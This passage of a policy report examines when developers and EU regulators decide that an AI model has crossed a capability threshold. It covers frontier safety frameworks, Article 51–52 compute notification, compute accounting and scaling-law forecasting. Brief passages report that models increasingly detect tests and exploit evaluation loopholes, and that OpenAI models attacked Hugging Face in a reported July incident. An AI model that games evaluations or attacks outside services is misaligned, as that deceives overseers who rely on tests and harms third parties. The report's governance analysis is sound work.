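# When in an AI Model's Lifecycle to Determine Whether It Has Crossed a Capability Threshold

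## What is a capability threshold determination, and at which stages can it be made?

A capability threshold determination is a decision by a developer or an authority that a particular AI model has or has not reached a capability threshold. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer takes on extra duties, such as guarding the model against theft, blocking certain uses, or reporting to a regulator. General-purpose models can do many kinds of work, from writing software to answering questions about chemistry, and some of that work is dangerous in the wrong hands. Several of the companies that build the most capable models, and some governments, have set thresholds for this reason.

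*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines capability thresholds as abilities, fixed in advance, at which additional safety measures become necessary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains the value of fixing criteria in advance in its discussion of the risk tiers that model providers define under EU rules: a provider with written criteria cannot loosen its tolerance when a release is near.

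### Thresholds stated as abilities and as proxies

Some thresholds describe what a model can do. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. A model reaches it when it can give novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures this help against what the same person could do with the tools available in 2021. Once a model crosses the threshold, OpenAI must keep it under stricter security and may not release it to outsiders without safeguards against misuse. A model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold if, for instance, an expert could use it to develop a highly dangerous new threat. At that level the duties begin while the model is still in development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has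 specified adequate safeguards.

The wording is loose enough that two careful evaluators could read the same test results and disagree. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, points out that it is unclear whether a "High" model enables 0.01% of novices or all of them.

Other thresholds use a quantity that tends to rise with capability, usually training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Compute is a stand-in here, because Article 51 requires that the model have "high impact capabilities", according to the consolidated text of July 2026 in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. The provider must notify the European Commission within two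 weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will, according to the text of Article 52 reproduced in *CHAPTER V* by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its hardware, according to Koessler and colleagues.

A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, without testing the model. But compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, which is itself an imperfect proxy for risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using compute thresholds as a first filter to identify models that deserve scrutiny, and capability thresholds as the main trigger for safety measures. In theory, they would prefer thresholds on risk itself, expressed as the likelihood and severity of harm, but they judge current estimates of AI risk too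 unreliable to base decisions on.

Training compute is also becoming a less reliable filter. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the compute for a model's main training run as its example of a proxy that can go wrong, because reinforcement learning and inference compute have grown in relative importance. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Inference compute is the computation used when someone runs the model, which a user can increase to get better results. Better data and designs also make models more capable without adding operations. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions "effective compute", a measure that accounts for gains in algorithmic efficiency, so that a model trained efficiently on fewer operations can rank with one trained inefficiently on more.

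OpenAI has since proposed a different measure, perplexity, which is how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. Perplexity would reflect gains from better algorithms that a raw count of operations misses. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki concedes that laboratories can hardly compare their perplexity values and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI wants to combine it with other evaluations. One company can be subject to both kinds of threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, depends on compute thresholds in law, while its *Preparedness Framework* does not.

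Deciding whether a model could help a novice build a weapon takes judgement, while deciding whether it has passed 10^25 FLOP is mostly bookkeeping. OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a score chosen beforehand as a sign that the model may have crossed the threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the results and can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for deeper study such as laboratory trials or expert probing. The company's leadership makes the final decision on the group's recommendations.

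Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used to require its chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" to determine whether a model was "sufficiently below" the threshold, rather than whether it had crossed it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes this policy, which Anthropic rewrote in February 2026. When results are ambiguous, a developer that asks whether the model has crossed the threshold may carry on after a middling score, whereas one that asks whether it is clearly below has to leave a safety margin, a gap between the measured ability and the threshold that allows for error and later gains.

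### From planning to withdrawal

During planning, the developer chooses the data, the design and the amount of compute. The model does not exist yet, so evidence about it has to come from earlier models and small trial versions.

Pre-training is the main training run and often the stage that uses the most compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the model learns patterns from large amounts of data, and the result is a "base model" with general knowledge and abilities. During the run, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, which testers can run like any other model. For example, before OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, outside testers worked for several months with snapshots from different stages of training (OECD, *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*).

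Post-training covers the training after that run. It includes reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. Fine-tuning a model on worked programming problems can add abilities, while fine-tuning it on examples of refusing dangerous requests can hide them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training. A checkpoint from the end of pre-training may therefore be much weaker than the finished product.

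Internal use begins when the developer's own staff start using the model. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) adapts a definition under which the model is available exclusively to the organisation that develops it, and adds that this can be temporary or permanent. OpenAI now treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, and says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage.

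At release, the developer gives outsiders access to the model. It may keep the model on its own computers and let customers send it requests, or publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) so that anyone can run and alter a copy.

A model's abilities can change after release. The developer may update it, and other people may fine-tune it, give it more inference compute or build scaffolds around it. A scaffold is software that gives a model tools, memory, planning steps or several attempts at a task. The same model can fail at a task in a chat window but complete it with a good scaffold.

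At the end comes withdrawal. A developer that hosts the model can switch it off. Published weights stay on other people's machines.

The idea of testing at all these points is older than most of the policies that now use it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023), by a group that included academics and staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, set it out in what it called an ambitious blueprint. Outside testers had already examined GPT-4 and Claude before their wider release, but the paper proposed testing throughout a model's development and deployment. Developers would study weaker models before a large training run to try to forecast its results, then test at regular intervals during the run. They would test again before external deployment, and possibly before internal deployment, with coding assistants for AI researchers as the main example. After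 release they would keep monitoring and reassessing the model, and could end the deployment at any time. The paper recommended that developers respond to bad results before or during training by delaying or pausing the run, changing the training methods or settling for a smaller model.

Shevlane and colleagues also cautioned against relying on the finished product alone, because results from the end of a long development process may reveal little about the base model, especially if the developer has fine-tuned the final version for safety.

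### Four claims that sound alike

Suppose a developer sets a capability threshold at a score of 60 on a test of hacking skill, and a checkpoint midway through training scores 45. The developer can truthfully report that the checkpoint fell short on this test, but three other possibilities remain open. The finished model may well score 60, which is a forecast. The checkpoint might score 60 today with a better scaffold or more time, which is a claim about latent ability. A product the company already sells, built on an older model but with good tools, might have passed 60 last month, which is a claim about the system in use.

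Latent ability is difficult to measure. Testers try to bring out the most a model can do, which is called elicitation. OpenAI tests at the highest-capability settings, with the best available scaffolds and on a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons. Even so, it treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get out of the model. For example, Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3 had been around for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could significantly raise its performance.

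High and low scores are not equally informative. If a test is a fair measure of an ability, one good run proves that the model has it. A poor run may only show that the testers did not find the right approach, so a finding that a model has not crossed a threshold always depends on the assumption that better elicitation would not change the result. Automated tests are proxies, though, and may not be fair measures. A model can do well on questions about laboratory work without being much use to a novice in the lab.

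The system in use can be more or less capable than the tested model. Filters and refusals may keep customers from using abilities that the model has, while a new tool may add abilities that the model lacked in testing.

| Stage | What testers can examine | What the evidence can support |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Earlier and smaller models, planned compute | A forecast only, though a firm one for a compute threshold |
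| Pre-training | Checkpoints | Findings about each checkpoint; a better forecast |
| Post-training | Nearly finished versions | Findings close to the final model; estimates of latent ability |
| Internal use | The model with the tools that staff give it | Findings about the system as staff use it |
| Release | The product version, with and without its safeguards | A finding about the system on release day, under the tested conditions |
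| Later updates and use by others | Changed versions, new scaffolds, records of use | Findings about the system in use; late proof of latent ability |
| Withdrawal | Stored copies and past records | Findings about what the model could do, useful for its successors |

OpenAI made several of these claims publicly about its model Astra. In December 2025, it was planning on a forecast that new models could pose a "high" risk, as Coulton reported in *OpenAI* (2025). On 7 August 2026, with Astra still in development, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that, based on preliminary test results and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, though it was not yet declaring that the model had crossed the threshold. On 1 September, after more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026)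 stated that the model met the threshold "with the right tools and access", so the determination was about the model plus a suitable scaffold. OpenAI released Astra two days later. Its *Safety overview* (2026) repeated the "Critical" rating, which describes what the model can do, and described stronger protections that limit customers' ability to use it for harmful cyber actions.

### Two ways to be wrong

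A determination can fail by declaring a threshold crossed when it is not, or by missing a crossing.

False alarms waste time and money, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives some idea of how much. Once OpenAI had determined that Astra might be "Critical", it required its strictest security for all work with the model, and a significant number of Astra workloads stayed paused until engineers had moved them to safer systems. The company estimated the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. It also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks, partly because of a separate incident in July in which other OpenAI models had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Astra turned out to be over the threshold, but the precautions would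 have taken about as much time and money if later tests had cleared it.

When a developer misses a crossing, it releases a dangerous model, or keeps using it internally, without the safeguards that the model's abilities call for. Bengio and colleagues warn that crossings have become easier to miss because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. In 2025, several companies could not rule out through pre-release testing that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards, risking a false alarm to avoid a miss.

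How serious it is to miss a threshold crossing depends on whether the developer can fix the mistake. AI Lab Watch regards misuse in biology and cybersecurity as relatively low-stakes for models that the developer hosts, since small-scale misuse will probably come first, someone will notice, and the company can withdraw the model. But one of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a capability is that the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. If that is true of biological weapons, withdrawing the model would come too late for the first victims, and the case for deciding early is much stronger than it would be for a wave of small frauds.

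An early decision rests on less evidence. Before training there is no model to test, and Shevlane and colleagues caution that some abilities emerge only at larger scale, which makes forecasts from small models much harder. At each later stage, developers can test something closer to the system people will use, but they have less time to build safeguards, and by release they may have customers waiting. After release, harm may already have begun. Bengio and colleagues call this problem for governments an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

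A developer can partly ease this dilemma by requiring stronger evidence for some actions than for others. Under its 2025 policy, OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal determination. A forecast is enough to justify this preparation, which wastes relatively little if the forecast proves wrong. Stopping a training run or withholding a product calls for better evidence, and the developer has to remain able to do either until it has that evidence. Shevlane and colleagues therefore advised developers not to make firm promises to customers or investors that they will deploy a particular model on a particular date.

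## What must a developer tell the EU, and when?

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that plans a large enough training run must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, before the model exists. This is possible because the developer can calculate its training compute without having a model to test.

### The presumption and the two-week limit

Under Article 51, as worded in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, a general-purpose AI model becomes a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" (a systemic-risk model, for short) if it has "high impact capabilities" according to suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. It also becomes one if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts.

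The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This standard rises whenever someone builds a better model, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that it has no fixed level. A developer would struggle to apply this standard to its own model, so Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and a developer that disagrees has to argue otherwise.

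The two-week limit for notifying the Commission is in Article 52. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 52* page also requires the provider to act "without delay", so two weeks is the outer limit, and a provider with its figures ready should send them sooner. The period starts when the model meets the condition or when "it becomes known that it will be met". "Provider" is the Act's word for a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Placing on the market means making the model available commercially in the EU for the first time, whether paid or free. (Lawyers disagree about models that a developer only uses internally.)

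The legislators explained their reasoning in recital 112, one of the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the Act. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, training takes considerable planning, including allocating compute in advance, so providers can know before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold. Early notice helps the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, anticipate what is coming to market. It matters most for models that the provider plans to publish as open source, because protective measures may be harder to apply after publication.

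The Commission can change the 10^25 compute threshold, or add benchmarks to it, through a delegated act, which is secondary law adopted under the AI Act. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that made a review of the threshold one of the year's priorities and moved work on the systemic-risk criteria down the list. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one, although dozens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. The Commission does not seem to have adopted such an act by December 2026, so developers apparently still have to use 10^25.

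### From an estimate to a notification

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set out a procedure for applying these articles. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

Before the large pre-training run, the provider should estimate the total compute it will use to train the model. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider notifies the European Commission within two weeks. The Commission says a provider may have to notify it before training ends if the provider can "reasonably foresee" that the model is "reasonably likely" to reach the threshold. This standard requires less certainty than "becomes known" in Article 52, and the Commission does not put a percentage on it.

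If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider has nothing to send yet, but it must keep a close watch on the compute it has used and expects to use, both during training and throughout the model's lifecycle. The Commission takes a broad view of that lifecycle. It starts with the large pre-training run and includes all later development by the provider or on its behalf, even after release. A provider that keeps training a released model therefore cannot start counting again from zero by giving the result a new name. (When another company modifies the model, a separate rule applies, which compares the compute of the modification with that of the original.)

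The notification is short. The provider gives its estimate in FLOP to two significant figures, for example 2.3×10^25, and explains how it reached that number, including any approximations. It submits the document through EU SEND, a secure platform named on the European Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A provider that accepts the systemic-risk label does not have to include test results or describe dangerous abilities at this point.

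### Which compute counts

In Annex A of its guidelines, the European Commission sets a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. This includes any compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, so a developer must count post-training, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as well as pre-training.

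Developers must also count some computation that does not update the model. A developer that generates private synthetic data for training must count the compute used to produce it, including the data it discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. A developer that combines the weights of existing models must count the compute that went into each of them.

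Other computation can stay out of the total:

- compute for tests and red-teaming (attempts to make a model misbehave), which only measure the model;
- compute for research whose only benefit to the model is what the researchers learned, such as failed experiments with synthetic data;
- compute for generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- compute for training helper models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning;
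- compute for training the parent model in distillation, where a developer trains a new model to imitate an existing one.

The Commission does not say how to treat the many attempts at tasks that a model makes during reinforcement learning. The general rule seems to cover them, since training uses them to update the model. A developer that counted only the updates could report a much lower total.

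Distillation is harder to reconcile with the rest of the guidelines. It can give a small model much of a large model's ability, and under Annex A the small model's developer need not count the compute that trained the large one. But the Commission treats later development by the same provider as part of the original model's lifecycle, and it lists distillation among the techniques that make it difficult to say where a model begins and ends. A developer that distils its own systemic-risk model could therefore read the guidelines as treating the result either as a new model far below the threshold or as a smaller form of the old one. The second reading seems closer to the purpose of the lifecycle rule, but the Commission has not said so explicitly.

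The estimate does not have to be exact. Providers may use any method as long as, in their best judgement, the true figure is within 30% of the one they report, and they should document their assumptions. The Commission describes two methods. In the hardware-based method, the developer multiplies the number of chips (N) by the length of use in seconds (L), the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second (H) and the average share of that speed actually used (U):

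C = N × L × H × U

For many large language models, the architecture-based method estimates training compute as roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (the fragments of text that the model reads). A model with 100 billion parameters would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.

### Two training plans

Suppose that a developer plans to use 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, for 60 days at 35% utilisation. The speed is close to that of Nvidia's H100, for which the Commission uses 989 trillion FLOP per second in one of its own examples. Sixty days is 5.184 million seconds, so the total is

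10^4 × 5.184×10^6 × 10^15 × 0.35 ≈ 1.8×10^25 FLOP.

The run uses about 3×10^23 FLOP a day and passes 10^25 after 33 days, but the developer could calculate this as soon as it had reserved the chips. The permitted 30% error makes no difference, because a figure 30% lower would still be 1.27×10^25, which is above the threshold. Utilisation would have to fall to about 19% for the run to end below the threshold.

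If the developer settles this plan ten days before training starts, it has until day 4 of the run to notify. If the two weeks started only when the model actually crossed the threshold, the deadline would be day 47, with less than two weeks of training left. The table shows the dates for a developer that uses all the time it has. It includes a deadline from the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which applies to companies that have signed it.

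| Day of the run | What happens | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | The developer settles the plan and estimates 1.8×10^25 FLOP | The two weeks begin |
| 0 | Pre-training starts | The model's lifecycle begins |
| 4 | Two weeks have passed since the estimate | Last day to notify |
| 32 | Four weeks have passed since notification | Last day for a signatory of the Code to confirm its safety framework |
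| 33 | Total compute passes 10^25 FLOP | The model becomes a systemic-risk model |
| 60 | Pre-training ends | The developer keeps counting compute in post-training |

A second developer plans to use 9×10^24 FLOP in total. This is below the threshold, so the developer does not notify the Commission, although with a 30% error the true figure could be as high as 1.17×10^25. The Commission does not tell providers to add the margin of error to their estimate, but a developer this close to the threshold would be unwise to assume the question is settled.

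Pre-training goes as planned, and the developer then decides to add 2×10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, which brings the total to 1.1×10^25. The two weeks start when it becomes foreseeable that the model will cross the threshold, but that date is less obvious than in the first plan. Perhaps researchers propose the extra training on 1 March, managers approve it on 20 March, and it runs at a steady rate for four weeks from 10 April. The total passes 10^25 halfway through the run, on 24 April. A developer that started counting then would have until 8 May, the last day of the run. Counting from the approval gives a deadline of 3 April, before the reinforcement learning begins.

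Approval looks like the latest defensible starting point for the notification period, since the developer has committed the compute by then. If managers were certain to accept the proposal, the crossing might already have been "reasonably likely" when it was made, which would bring the deadline forward to 15 March. If the developer had planned the reinforcement learning from the start, it should have included that compute in its first estimate and notified the Commission before pre-training.

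### When the other duties begin

A provider can notify the Commission about a model that is not yet a systemic-risk model. According to the European Commission, the classification takes effect when the model actually meets the condition, and the provider must comply from then on with the extra duties in Article 55, such as risk assessment and incident reporting. In the first plan, these duties begin on day 33, when the model is a little over halfway through pre-training.

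The Commission also expects providers to assess and mitigate systemic risk throughout the lifecycle, which begins on day 0. The guidelines do not explain how this applies to the first 33 days of a run that is certain to cross the threshold. A developer that waited until the classification date to apply full security could leave a valuable model less well protected for a month and then have to tighten security during the run. Having the security in place from the start is easier, and the early notification gives the AI Office a chance to ask for it. The Office encourages informal cooperation during training.

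Failing to notify the Commission does not delay a developer's duties, which begin when the model meets the condition. The Commission can also designate the model as a systemic-risk model and fine the developer. If the Commission instead designates a model under the Act's wider criteria, the duties begin when it informs the developer.

Notification also starts a deadline for the safety paperwork of companies that have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that gives providers a straightforward way to show that they comply with the Act. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) calls for each signatory to write a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks. The signatory must confirm this framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission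 and no later than two weeks before placing the model on the market. It must give the AI Office access to an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework.

Both limits apply, so the earlier date counts. For a model that takes months to finish, that is usually the four-week limit. The two-week limit comes first if the developer releases the model less than six weeks after notifying, which could easily happen when a late round of reinforcement learning takes a nearly finished model over the threshold. If the developer does that training after release, the two-week limit has already passed before the model becomes a systemic-risk model, so only the four-week limit can still be met. The deadline should be easy to meet for a company that already has a framework for earlier models, and hardest for a developer with its first systemic-risk model.

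The framework covers more than compute. The Code (Samwald et al.) asks the company to set criteria that divide each main risk into tiers, list the safeguards it would need at each tier, and estimate when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company has to give its assumptions. The AI Office can therefore learn of a capability that a developer expects but has not yet built. The Code also asks for lighter evaluations at chosen trigger points during the lifecycle, and for a full risk assessment at least before the model goes on the market.

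### Contesting the presumption

A developer may have spent 1.2×10^25 FLOP on an inefficient run, or on a model that does well only in a narrow field. Article 52 lets a provider argue, when it notifies, that the model exceptionally does not present systemic risks. The European Commission says the provider bears the burden of proof and its arguments must be strong enough to call the presumption "manifestly" into question.

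Because a provider may notify before training, it can rely on forecasts. The Commission asks for whatever information the provider has about the model's achieved or anticipated capabilities, including actual or forecast benchmark results. Researchers can produce a forecast with a scaling analysis, in which they train smaller models and extend the trend in their scores to the planned size. The Commission also strongly advises providers to include other facts that affect capability, such as the number of parameters, the training data and techniques, the tools the model will use and how much text it can take in at once. It then compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification. It also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold, so a developer at 1.1×10^25 starts from a better position than one at 1.8×10^25.

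The Commission does not let a provider avoid the classification by promising safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, because the risk they are meant to control still exists. The provider can, however, count safeguards towards its duty to reduce that risk.

Sending arguments does not suspend any duties. If the model passes 10^25 FLOP while the Commission is considering them, the provider has to comply in the meantime. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it first sends the provider a draft decision to respond to. If it accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider.

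A developer must notify the Commission again if the facts behind an acceptance change substantially, if it learns that they will, or if it learns that the information was substantially wrong or incomplete. For example, a developer might forecast a score of 55 on a demanding benchmark where the leading models score around 80, and the Commission might accept that its model will be well behind them. If the model scores 78 after post-training, the developer must notify the Commission again, and the Commission can reverse its decision. The guidelines do not specify how many days the developer has to do this.

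This gives developers less reason to make an optimistic forecast, since a low one helps them only until better evidence arrives. It also gives test results a legal significance that they don't have for other models. But a developer could still delay the better evidence by testing late or half-heartedly, and the guidelines set no testing schedule for a model once the Commission has accepted the developer's arguments about it.

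Providers may use the exception more often than the legislators intended. It was written for unusual models, but as the most advanced models improve, training compute slightly above 10^25 operations becomes a weaker sign that a model is among them. If dozens of models pass the threshold, as Bertuzzi reported, many of their providers could argue with some justification that they are far from the frontier. The Commission would then have to assess these models one by one, when it could solve the problem for all of them by raising the threshold.

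### A test result starts no two-week period

The early notification depends on a narrow reading of what triggers it. Article 52 refers to the condition in Article 51(1)(a), that a model has high-impact capabilities, and does not mention compute. On a plain reading, a developer that trained a model with 6×10^24 FLOP and found in testing that it matched the best models in the world would have two weeks to notify the Commission.

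The European Commission takes a different view in its guidelines, tying notification to the requirements that lead to the presumption of high-impact capabilities. Unless a delegated act adds others, the Commission recognises only two such requirements, both based on compute: the model's own training compute, and the compute that a downstream modifier uses to change a systemic-risk model. Discovering a capability through testing therefore does not start the two-week notification period.

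The reading has some merit. There is no clear date on which a model becomes "as capable as the most advanced models", and a developer could argue for months about whether its model had met that standard. A duty that began with a positive test result would also give developers a reason to test less. A compute trigger avoids both problems and comes earlier.

But it leaves a gap for efficient models. If the 6×10^24 model matches the best, it meets the definition of a systemic-risk model, and the Commission says the extra duties apply from the moment a model meets it. The provider would have these duties without having to tell anyone about the model. The Commission could designate the model, but would first have to find out about it, perhaps from its scientific panel, a complaint or a whistleblower. A provider that believes, or prefers to believe, that its model falls short of the best may never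 raise the question. The gap is likely to grow as developers get more capability out of each operation, unless the Commission adopts benchmarks as a second trigger.

The developer of a model above the compute threshold notifies once, perhaps months before anyone knows whether the model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. If testing later shows that it can, Article 52 does not require a second notification. For example, OpenAI's determination in September 2026 that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity would not by itself have started a two-week notification period. The AI Office might still learn of such a finding from the reports that signatories of the Code send it, from an incident report, or by asking.

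### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission expected notice by 16 August 2025 from developers that were then training systemic-risk models for later release or planning to. Providers of models that were already on the market when the duties took effect have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission had no power to enforce the rules until 2 August 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software for recruitment or credit checks. It did not delay the duties of general-purpose model providers or the Commission's power to fine them.

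The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's guidance page *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* presents informal discussions with developers as the first choice and formal powers as a fallback where discussions are not enough.

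It first used those powers within a month, when it sent companies formal requests for information. Sources disagree on the date. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in dealings with the AI Office, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq, a site that publishes articles by law firms, gives 29 August. News reports from 26 August support Mätzler's date and rule out Mondaq's. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quoted Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, as confirming that the Commission had used its new powers that week. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies had received requests.

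The Commission sent separate requests about safety and copyright. For safety, it asked developers of the most advanced models how they protect their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give to external evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. The copyright request went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data or had not answered informal questions. In October, Virkkunen said about ten companies had received the safety request and about twenty the copyright request, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Those figures fit Borak's total better than the August reports that more than 30 companies had received the copyright request alone.

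Virkkunen at first declined to name the companies. In October she confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, along with several Chinese firms, as Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) reported. She told Euractiv that the Commission had not written to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some of them for months. A company that did not receive a request may therefore already be in contact with the Commission.

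It is less clear what a company risks by ignoring a first request. Mätzler notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, the Commission would have to send a second request before it could fine the company, whereas Mondaq lists ignoring a request among the grounds for a fine. Both agree that a company eventually has to answer.

The reported questions are about what developers do to keep their models safe. None of the public accounts describes a dispute over a late notification, a fine for failing to notify, or a model that the Commission designated against its developer's wishes. Developers may have notified on time, or the Commission may have dealt with any delays in private.

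Outsiders could partly check this against the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and keep up to date, subject to the protection of business secrets. It is unclear whether the Commission has published the list, and coverage of the first months of enforcement does not mention it. Even a complete list might not show when each developer notified the Commission or how early it could have known.

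## How well can a threshold crossing be foreseen?

A developer can notify the EU before training because it can calculate compute in advance. But no formula turns compute into a prediction of what the model will be able to do, such as the probability that it can help a novice make a pathogen. The closest thing researchers have is a formula for a model's average error on text.

### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next fragment of text, and researchers measure how wrong its predictions are. They call this error the loss. Kaplan and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss falls along a regular curve, a power law, as developers add parameters, data or compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form:

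L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

C is the training compute, and L(C) is the loss of a model trained with that much. L∞ is the floor, the loss that would remain however much compute the developer added. A is a constant that researchers fit to the data, and α sets how quickly the loss approaches the floor. Kaplan and colleagues' formula had no floor. Later researchers added one because it improved the fit, according to *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024), and some of them interpret the floor as the unpredictability of language.

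If α is 0.1, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the part of the loss above the floor by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79. If that part is 1.00 at 10^23 FLOP, it should be 0.79 at 10^24 and 0.63 at 10^25. These points lie on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, so a developer can train a few small models, draw the line through their results and extend it to the size it plans to build. The method depends on the training recipe staying the same, because different setups have different slopes. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the law as a local fit to data, not a universal theorem.

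An accurate forecast of a model's loss is little help in predicting its dangerous abilities, because loss is an average over all kinds of text. A model can lower its loss by improving at grammar, recipes or chemistry. Text about growing pathogens is such a small share of the total that a model could get much better at predicting it while its loss barely changed. Owen (2024) ran into this problem with BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tests. According to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), he could predict models' combined score from a scaled measure of training compute, but not their scores on individual tasks. A capability threshold for cyberattacks or biological weapons is much more like an individual task than a combined score.

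### The dispute over sudden jumps

BIG-Bench also started a debate about whether performance on individual tasks can be forecast even in principle. In 2022, Srivastava and colleagues noticed that scores on some of its tasks jumped suddenly as models grew. The same year, Wei and colleagues discussed at length such "emergent" abilities, which small models lack and larger ones have. If abilities really arrive this way, testing small models is of little use for forecasting, since they all score close to zero until the jump.

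Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps depend heavily on how researchers score the test, and that a jump on one measure can be a smooth rise on another. A ten-step task shows how this could happen if a model gets credit only for completing all ten steps. A model that gets each step right half the time, independently of the others, completes the task 0.1% of the time. Its success rate rises to 3% at 70% accuracy per step, 11% at 80%, and 35% at 90%. A researcher who looked only at completed tasks would see almost no progress and then a jump, even though accuracy on each step had improved steadily.

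Forecasters can follow the score on each step and see progress long before any model finishes the task. The leap in the all-or-nothing score is still real, and it matters for thresholds because a novice who gets nine steps out of ten right has no weapon. The people who write thresholds can use the smoother per-step score as a warning if they know what the steps are and can score them, which is feasible for hacking. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models, reports how many steps of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network each model completes on average, and how often it finishes. Laboratory work is harder to score this way, because much of it depends on handling that a tester cannot mark as right or wrong on a screen.

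### Forecasts from smaller models

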